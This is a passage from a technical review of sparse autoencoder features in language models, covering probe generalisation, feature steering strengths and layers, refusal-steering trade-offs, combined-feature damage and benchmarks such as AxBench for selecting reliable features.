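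Probes are not always reliable either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information available. They chose the features and trained the probes on questions about Wikipedia passages. On other questions of the same kind, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

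Heindrich and colleagues then changed the form of the task. One new dataset contained questions about the value of expressions such as $n \times t$, with no value given for $t$. Another contained questions about the age of a person who was either a celebrity or unknown. Both the probe and the features did well on the equations at the later of two layers. On the age questions, the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Overall, they found that the features' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes'.

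The team also found features in the dictionary that worked on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities at the earlier layer, but their search on Wikipedia questions, which chose features in the usual way, had not selected them. Combining more features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar ones. A developer who cannot collect examples of an unfamiliar context in advance has the same problem finding the features that work there.

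Some results are positive. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal features helped linear probes generalise to unfamiliar adversarial prompts. Heindrich and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which features for detecting bioweapons content generalised well to other languages in some settings, although changing the text format could make them less accurate.

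Researchers disagree about how much these comparisons count against SAEs. Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the DeepMind result with its authors, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not yield detectors that generalise better than linear probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right ones. Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may use. Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable. Nanda took the large gap to suggest that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept for the model.

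Newer work makes the choice between linear classifiers and SAE features look less simple. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares them as detectors of concepts in images, using the F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most cases and gives few false alarms. A linear classifier scored about 0.998 on its own training data, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE scored 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it had more help from labelled examples. The paper also warns that a detector can correctly reject unfamiliar images that lack a concept but still miss many that contain it.

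Linear probes and SAEs can also fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination, if the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) illustrates this with three artificial concepts. The training data include the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. An SAE failed on the missing pair even when the researchers supplied the correct values of the concepts during training. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active concepts separately for each input, recovered all three. If language models behave like this example, a probe that works on new jailbreaks could still fail on a known form of deception when it appears in a subject that the training data never paired it with.

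## Does steering still work when the strength, layer or combination changes?

Even when a feature has an accurate label, someone using it to steer a model must choose the strength, the layer, and whether to change other features at the same time. Ronge and colleagues tried several strengths on a few Llama features and found that small changes in strength sometimes had effects one wouldn't expect from the label.

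One of these features (16/12285) is the only one in its layer with a label about tennis. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model named baseball. When steered with the feature at a coefficient of 1, it named soccer, then basketball, and never mentioned tennis. At 2, it named tennis and praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer, then turned to golf, swimming and other sports.

The researchers suggest that the label may be inadequate or that steering sometimes takes detours. Their fixed random seed allows a duller explanation. Suppose the unsteered model gives baseball a probability of 50%, soccer 30% and tennis 20%. Suppose also that the program choosing the next word lays these options end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the one where a random number falls. If that number is always 0.45, the choice changes like this:

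| Steering | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Choice at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | Baseball |
| Weak | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 1 | Soccer |
| Strong | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 1 | Tennis |

Here steering makes only tennis more likely, and soccer becomes less likely at each step, yet soccer still appears on the way to tennis. With some other sampling methods, the switch to soccer would mean that steering had made soccer more likely relative to baseball. Running the prompt with many seeds would show which explanation is right.

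Steering with a feature for the effects of coffee on health (15/4922) worked only within a narrow range of coefficients. At 5, the model named coffee as its favourite drink and generated fluent text about freshly ground beans. At 6, it named hot tea but soon returned to coffee. At 8, it named tea again, then produced incoherent strings such as "grind grind coffee". Ronge and colleagues take the switch to tea as an early sign of this breakdown. Some other features had no visible effect below a coefficient of 10, so a coefficient that works for one feature may not work for another.

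Suppression also works only within a limited range. The researchers separately suppressed each of the five coffee features in layer 18 on a prompt about breakfast. At a strength of −2, the model still included a cup of coffee when they suppressed the feature for coffee's cultural significance. At −10, suppressing any of the five produced fluent text about a breakfast without coffee. At −20, suppressing one feature made the model describe a set of bags, and suppressing another made it repeat a vulgar word. At −50, suppressing any of the five made the model produce only fragments of words.

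Steering with a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" (18/16371) seemed to have the same effect at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. Asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered model named the hummingbird, and the steered model named the American robin in all three cases. But the description of the robin was wrong at 10, where the model gave it a weight of 465 grams, against about 80 for a real one, and a record speed of 140 miles per hour. Ronge and colleagues say that only the description changed and that it remained correct for robins. At 5, the model described the robin as flying long distances. People usually mention speed and distance when describing racing pigeons, and the feature fires on "Racing Pigeon". Steering may therefore have kept changing the description as the coefficient rose, even though the bird's name stayed the same.

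### Early, middle and late layers

Ronge and colleagues report a qualitative impression that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and tended to have little effect in late layers.

Part of the pattern may come from the size of the coefficients relative to the residual stream. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, the typical length of the residual stream vector is roughly equal to the layer number. An added vector of length 10 is therefore about twice as long as the stream vector in layer 5, two-thirds as long in layer 15 and one-third as long in layer 30. A fixed coefficient would make the output chaotic when applied in early layers and have little effect in late ones, even if every layer were equally easy to steer. The "coff" feature in layer 29, which changed the model's favourite drink at a coefficient of 10 but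 not at 5, fits this explanation. Depth probably matters as well, and comparing layers with the added vector scaled to the stream's length in each would show how much.

A developer can also test whether a steering recipe tuned on one layer works on another. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned theirs only on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, in the second half of the model, and held out layer 17, which they chose arbitrarily, as a test. Without a held-out layer, a good result may reflect only a search for settings that happened to work.

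### A usable range has two ends

Anthropic measured the effect of strength more systematically a few months after its Golden Gate demonstration. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The team checked the model's abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. MMLU accuracy held up at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern.

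Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of steering outside the range that preserves ability. Claude had to complete a sentence about a nurse while the team amplified a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a strength of 5, Claude completed the sentence and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching. The Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email demonstrations, from an earlier study, both used 10 times the feature's maximum. Durmus's study refers to the earlier one for its method, which implies that they share a scale. If they do, both demonstrations also lie outside that range.

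As Ronge and colleagues point out, preserved ability does not show that steering did anything, because a feature with no influence would also leave MMLU scores unchanged at any strength. But the Anthropic team also measured intended effects within the range that preserved ability. Moving the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced a measure of age bias by 17%.

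One result from the same study supports the objection. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9% over the whole range, though it passed the MMLU test as easily as the others. A usable range therefore has a lower end, where the intended effect becomes large enough to matter, as well as an upper end, where other abilities begin to suffer. Nothing in the study suggests that the 29 features shared a lower end as they did an upper one, and some may have no usable range at all.

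Steering had side effects even at strengths between −5 and 5. The gender bias feature increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, over five times the effect of the feature labelled as being about immigration. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the texts on which a feature fires do not reliably predict the effects of steering with it, and that steering might not yet be a dependable way to make targeted changes.

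Some of these effects may arise because certain opinions tend to appear together in the training text. Without steering, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%, depending on which position on abortion the team described in the prompt. The study also tested only 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions and only ten answers per question. The 2026 paper *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* examines whether researchers can predict such effects before they steer.

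An open-source attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with the Eiffel Tower shows how narrow the range of usable strengths can be in a smaller model. It used a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. Anthropic usually steers at 5 to 10 times the maximum activation, which here would be about 24 to 48, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish. The best strength was about twice the maximum, or half the typical length of the residual stream vector in that layer.

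Even this setting depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

The project then tested the best strength on 400 prompts. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the project combined the grades as a harmonic mean:

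$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

$H$ is zero if any grade is zero, so an answer cannot make up for broken grammar by mentioning the Eiffel Tower more often. The steered model averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower. The steered model's average grades were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, which would give an $H$ of about 1.0 if every answer had received those grades. Its actual average was much lower because many answers got a zero on at least one grade. Clamping the feature and penalising repetition improved the results, but the steered model still scored below the prompted one.

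### What stronger refusal costs

The trade-off is clearest for a feature that a developer might want to amplify. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested which of them increased refusals on 250 other prompts. The best was feature 22373, which they clamped to absolute activations of 10 and 12 rather than to multiples of its maximum.

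The table compares the steered model with the original and with a version instructed to consider safety. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many written to mislead a model. The multi-turn attacks lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages.

| Measure | Unsteered | Safety instruction | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
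| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering worked as intended, and a feature found from a single prompt worked on many kinds of harm. But at a strength of 10, it increased refusals of safe prompts slightly more than refusals of unsafe ones. Raising the strength to 12 made the model refuse another 5% of the unsafe prompts but halved its mathematics score. Guessing on MMLU would give about 25%, so at 12 the model's answers no longer reflected most of what it had known.

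The lost accuracy came from wrong answers rather than refusals, since O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others. Amplifying a philosophy feature could reduce accuracy even more, so the loss isn't specific to safety features. In one answer with that feature amplified, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

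The result may depend on the choice of layer. O'Brien and colleagues steered after the sixth layer because their SAE had the lowest training loss there, but Ronge and colleagues saw chaotic behaviour in Llama's early layers. But a first test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same kind of trade-off. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would avoid most of the loss in performance on ordinary requests.

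### The steering grid

Most of these studies vary the strength of one feature at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers should also vary what they steer. The rows of their grid are one feature alone, several features together, and random directions that disturb the residual stream by the same amount. The columns are strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification. Researchers usually confirm a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which fills a single cell of the grid.

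They applied the grid to three small chat models, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their prompts invited the model to reflect, for instance by asking what question fascinated it. The other three were controls that asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. They set the strengths in proportion to the length of each model's residual stream vector, up to 1,000 in either direction for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama.

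The first row shows whether a feature has a different kind of effect at different strengths. The researchers distinguish a steady response, a breakdown into bad text, and a "mode switch", in which the text stays coherent but the effect changes. Their main example is a Qwen feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself, such as that it has no feelings. On questions about the model's identity, 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. When the researchers amplified the feature to a strength of 500, the share fell to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At 1,000, none of the answers contained a disclaimer.

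The answers were only partly coherent after the switch. At a strength of 500, 12 of 96 answers avoided both repeated five-word phrases and an unusually small vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed it to −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the variety of words stayed at 98% of normal. The share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimers, but 61.1% of the answers contained both.

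A poor label explains some of the surprise. Language models that relabelled the Qwen feature from unsteered text, without knowing its first label, called it introspective reflection on personal thoughts, which would have led a developer to expect a contemplative voice. The original label came from the team's own collection of answers rather than a broad body of text, so the case is weaker evidence against labels made in the usual way.

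### When broken text passes the checks

To find a usable range, a developer needs to know when the output has broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common automatic checks miss much of the damage. The one they tested flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times. Text that recycles whole phrases passes this check. In one Qwen condition the check flagged nothing, although the ratio of distinct words to total words had fallen to 35% of normal and every answer failed a stricter test of repetition and vocabulary.

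Another common check for nonsense measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. However, repetitive nonsense is easier to predict than a coherent change of voice. Filtering by surprise would have discarded the contemplative voice, an interesting result that was 6.8 times as surprising as normal text. It would have kept the broken output of another feature, single words separated by commas, which was only 1.3 times as surprising.

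These weaknesses shaped the team's search for more mode switches. Before generating any text, they fixed a rule that required few flagged answers, limited surprise and a drop of at least 30 percentage points in a feature's typical vocabulary. They applied it to the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to reflective answers, using 12,000 completions. Only one feature passed, the one that made the model write words separated by commas. The team then searched for the largest shifts in vocabulary, but AI judges rejected all ten leading candidates as broken text.

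This null result does not show that mode switches are rare. At the strengths that changed Qwen's style, the model was already repeating phrases, so there was little coherent text to search for a switch. The rule would also have missed the disclaimer feature, whose typical vocabulary became more common when the voice changed. The screen tried only two strengths in each direction, so it could have missed a switch at strength 250. The clean evidence for mode switches therefore comes from one Gemma feature, and their frequency is unknown.

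### Features that do damage only together

The second row of the grid tests combinations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features in Qwen: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them to −500 left the recipe and the tyre instructions intact. Suppressing all three removed the content of both texts but kept their layout. The recipe became "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with invented codes where the quantities should have been.

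Steering three features at once also pushes the model harder than steering one. The length of three unit vectors added together depends on their cosine similarities:

$$\lVert \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{d}_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

Joint suppression at −500 is therefore a push of length 956, close to the length for one feature at −1,000. A fair comparison has to match the size of the push, so the table below does this for each model. For Qwen, it counts answers filled with placeholder codes on all six prompts. For the other two models, it counts answers to the control prompts that the simple check flagged as broken.

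| Model | Three features together | One feature, similar push | Random directions, similar push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppressed | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Gemma, amplified | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 38.9%, with a push 16% larger | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Llama, suppressed | 20.8% of 24 | 12.5% of 24 | 0 of 120 |

The random directions show that not every push of this size causes the same damage. The counts understate the contrast in Qwen, because three of the six flagged answers from random directions contained only ordinary brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, produced no placeholder codes in 360 answers. They did cause other damage, and all five triggered the simple check more often than the original three. The random directions in Qwen also triggered it more often, in 8.5% of answers compared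 with 4.2% for the original three. The three features therefore cause an unusual kind of damage in Qwen, but not necessarily more damage.

The evidence that combining features matters, beyond the total strength of the push, is weaker. In Llama, pushing one feature as hard as three combined did about as much harm, within the uncertainty of such small samples. In Qwen, the margins of error for 1.1% and 9.7% overlap slightly. The distinction matters little for a developer who adds features at the same coefficient, because three settings that are safe individually can still be unsafe together.

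Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, even at a single strength. It would help if researchers could predict a combination from the effects of its parts. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by removing different subsets of features that were already active and measuring how the model's answer changed. Let $g(S)$ be the measured behaviour when only the features in $S$ remain from the selected group. For two features, the interaction is

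$$I_{ij} = g(\{i,j\}) - g(\{i\}) - g(\{j\}) + g(\varnothing).$$

If it is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects. Qwen's three features are an extreme example of effects that don't add this way, because each is harmless alone but together they cause harm.

Ma and colleagues selected 16 active features for each prompt. These have 65,536 possible subsets, so the team fitted its predictions to 256 of them and tested on another 128. When the team predicted each subset's effect by adding up the effects of its single features, the predicted ranking of subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking over 18 pairings of model and task. Including interactions between pairs of features raised this to 0.996. The features also combined more predictably than other sets of directions spanning the same part of activation space, which counts in favour of SAEs.

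Prediction was much worse when the researchers combined features as steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlation was 0.587 when predicting from single effects and 0.779 when pairs were included. The two experiments differ in more than one way, but a likely reason is that removing an active feature keeps the model closer to its normal states than adding a direction does. Pairwise predictions also need more data, since 16 features have 120 pairs. A developer could use these predictions to find promising combinations, but would still have to test the chosen one directly.

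*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) takes another approach, using small trained components called gates to vary the strength of each steering vector with the context. Training the gates together lets each adjust to the others while the directions stay fixed. Across nine models, nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, this worked better than constant strengths. The method uses steering vectors, not SAE features, but it addresses the problem seen with the Eiffel Tower feature, where no single strength suited both prompts. The gates need training for the behaviours they are to combine, so a developer cannot simply pick a labelled feature and turn it up.

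## Can reliable features be picked out in advance?

The failures that Ronge and colleagues found would matter little if developers could identify reliable features before using them. Several teams have tried to build a filter to do this. The features it selects must work on prompts that weren't used to select them. The filter must also keep at least one feature for each concept people need, because a safety team can't rely on one that keeps features for coffee and tennis but rejects all those for deception.

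### How AxBench scores steering

Most of this work relies on the benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built in *AXBENCH*. They took the labels of 500 SAE features at each of four places in Google's Gemma 2 models and treated each label as a concept to steer towards. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The team used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five.

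AxBench compared SAE features with several alternatives. Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights on example answers. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, learns a single direction from labelled examples and uses it for both detection and steering. "Difference of averages" is a steering vector built from texts with and without the concept. The detection column gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

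| Method | Steering, Gemma 2 9B layer 20 | Steering, average of all places | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |

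At layer 20 of the larger model, prompting beat the SAE feature on 97.6% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. The steered answers had an average score of 0.191. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at least four-fifths of the steered answers received at least one zero rating.

Bad labels probably explain some of those zeros. If the "coff" feature were in the test, steering that produced coffins would fail, because the feature is labelled as coffee. The other methods learn from texts written to fit the label, so they avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues accept that the results partly reflect poor labels. But the last row of the table shows that better matching is not enough to fix steering. When the team used labelled examples to find the feature that best detects each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

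### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argued that the features that respond to a concept are mostly not the ones that make the model write about it, and they devised a score for each role.

Both scores start from a list $L$ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. The team then collected up to 100 sentences that activate the feature and noted the most strongly activated token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $L$:

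$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," while the researchers amplify the feature by a factor of 10. They find the token from $L$ that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

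For a token near the top of the ranking, $r/|V|$ is almost zero, so the output score is roughly the rise in probability of one expected token. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would take just over a day, and Llama Scope's million features about ten weeks. The score comes from a quick trial of steering, so it does not predict a feature's effect from the dictionary alone.

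A Gemma 2 feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Moderate steering did not bring the word into the text. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with the "coff" feature in Llama similarly produced strings of "ins" and "ees". By contrast, a "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

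Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all, and found that features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third show the reverse. Steering with a feature that scored highly on both often produced words associated with the expected word. For instance, steering with a "contact" feature filled the text with "lenses".

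If this holds generally, a developer will often need different features for monitoring a concept and for steering with it, and success at one task will be weak evidence of success at the other. Few features would then meet Ronge and colleagues' definition, which requires a single feature to do both.

However, both scores depend on individual tokens. A feature for deception or flattery could change what a model writes without strongly favouring any particular 20 tokens, and would then score low on both. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic expected to find abstract concepts, scored low on both. A filter based on output scores may therefore discard some of the features that matter most for safety.

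### How much of the gain comes from filtering?

Arad and colleagues first tested their filter by counting how many tokens from $L$ appeared in each steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But the filter and the test use the same list of tokens, so some agreement between them is expected. AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge looks for the labelled concept. The table compares the original AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B with those of Arad and colleagues.

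| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Same, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true if the first row is compared with the last. But their scores were higher than AxBench's even before filtering. At layer 20, the new set-up accounts for 0.102 of the total rise of 0.355, or 29%, and filtering accounts for the rest. At layer 31, the set-up accounts for 75%. Filtering alone multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Even the filtered features scored far below prompting, which scored 1.075 and 1.072 in the original benchmark.

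The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and drew their instructions from a wider range of sources. Their appendix also describes a different order of averaging. AxBench combines the three ratings for each answer and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then combine the averages. Suppose all five answers get 2 for instruction and fluency, but only one contains the concept, with a rating of 2. The two calculations give

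$$\frac{2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.4} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}} \approx 0.86.$$

The second method never gives a lower score than the first. The filtered SAE scores therefore can't safely be compared with AxBench's published figures for other methods, as Arad and colleagues do when they rank SAEs above ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But their intervention, as they describe it, leaves out the SAE's error term, which may have lowered the SAE scores because the imperfect reconstruction also damages the steered model's output.

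The gain from 0.293 to 0.546 avoids these problems, because both figures come from the same set-up. Yet filtering doesn't improve any feature. It raises the average by removing the concepts whose features steer badly, so a developer also needs to know how many concepts are left. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Arad and colleagues do not report the share of AxBench concepts that survived the threshold of 0.1, but their averages set an upper limit. If a share $q$ survived with an average of 0.546, and the rest scored at least zero, then

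$$0.293 \geq 0.546\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \leq 54\%.$$

At least 46% of the concepts therefore lost their feature, and the share may be much higher. Some of those concepts could have other features that steer well, as coffee did in Llama, but the benchmark pairs each concept with only one feature.

*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this loss by plotting the steering score against the share of feature-concept pairs that a filter keeps. In its own filter, a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what steering with it does. On 500 pairs from Gemma 2 2B, the area under this filter's curve was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output score. The output score must therefore have done about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered average was only 0.140 out of 2, so even a 23% improvement leaves most steering attempts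 unsuccessful.

### Labels from people instead of language models

Jørgensen and Hansen looked for better labels. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted that a tag applied if the share exceeded a threshold. They then scored each pairing of a feature and a tag with an adjusted version of F1:

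$$\text{F1}^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false alarms, $FN$ the number of misses, and $\pi$ the share of posts with the tag. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that are active throughout posts on a topic over features that also fire when a post mentions it in passing.

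They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation, which keeps the answers used to choose a strength separate from those used to score it.

On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. The new set-up does not explain the improvement, because 100 random features with their usual machine-written labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Choosing a separate strength for each feature does not explain it either. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept, using fewer instructions.

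Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with these short tags than with machine-written labels. But on the concept rating alone, the selected features came close to prompting, while features with machine-written labels were far behind. The tags therefore seem to describe what the features do to the output. The output score helped only modestly. Even without it, the selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their machine-written labels, so matching features to topics had already picked out better ones.

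The researchers chose the 50 pairs before measuring how well the pairs steer, so the averages are a fair guide to how well the procedure works on topics like these. The improvement also appeared at layer 17 and on four forums they had excluded from tuning. These results are good evidence that people can find dependable features for common topics.

It provides no estimate for the rest of the dictionary, which has about 131,000 features. The minimum of 50 posts also favours popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. A safety team looking for a rare kind of deception might have few labelled examples, and a team with plenty could use them to train a probe or fine-tune the model. AxBench's LoRA needed only 72 example answers per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

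### Are interpretable features better at steering?

Label scores already exist for many dictionaries, so it would be convenient if they also predicted how well a dictionary steers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each one's average label score with its average AxBench score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would also steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse. Since the study compares whole dictionaries, it does not show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary.

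Wang and colleagues also proposed a new filter. They amplify a feature while the model reads a short neutral phrase and measure the change in the probability of the most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

The new measure selects features with large changes in either direction, whatever the token is. On Gemma 2 9B, the average steering score was 0.142 without a filter, 0.255 with the output score and 0.289 with the new measure. On the 2B model, the averages were 0.133, 0.233 and 0.328.

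These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE, some with only a few features, and kept the subset that steered best. The best of several small subsets would usually beat the overall average even if $\Delta C$ were useless. A fair test would fix the rule first and then apply it to new features.

The paper's most striking conclusion is that interpretability no longer predicts steering among the best features. The evidence is a correlation of −0.069 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07) between each SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from filtering. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large gain, so the result does not show that labels are irrelevant for the features that steer best.

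*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also found a gap between detection and influence in individual features. The features that responded most selectively to a property of the task were not the ones whose removal changed the model's behaviour most. It proposes that some features are "selective but inert", meaning they detect something reliably but removing them has no effect. One possible reason is that the model stores the same information in several places.

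The problem also affects methods that steer with many features at once. These methods usually rank features by how differently they activate on examples with and without the desired behaviour, and keep the top ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

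Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, which can give one part of a concept a high rank and a similar part a low one. Their remedy adds features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. It raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, though the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The ranked groups were useful even without this remedy. With the best group, 81% of Llama 2 7B's outputs passed a toxicity test, compared with 68% with an ordinary steering vector and 63% without steering.

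### What a feature connects to

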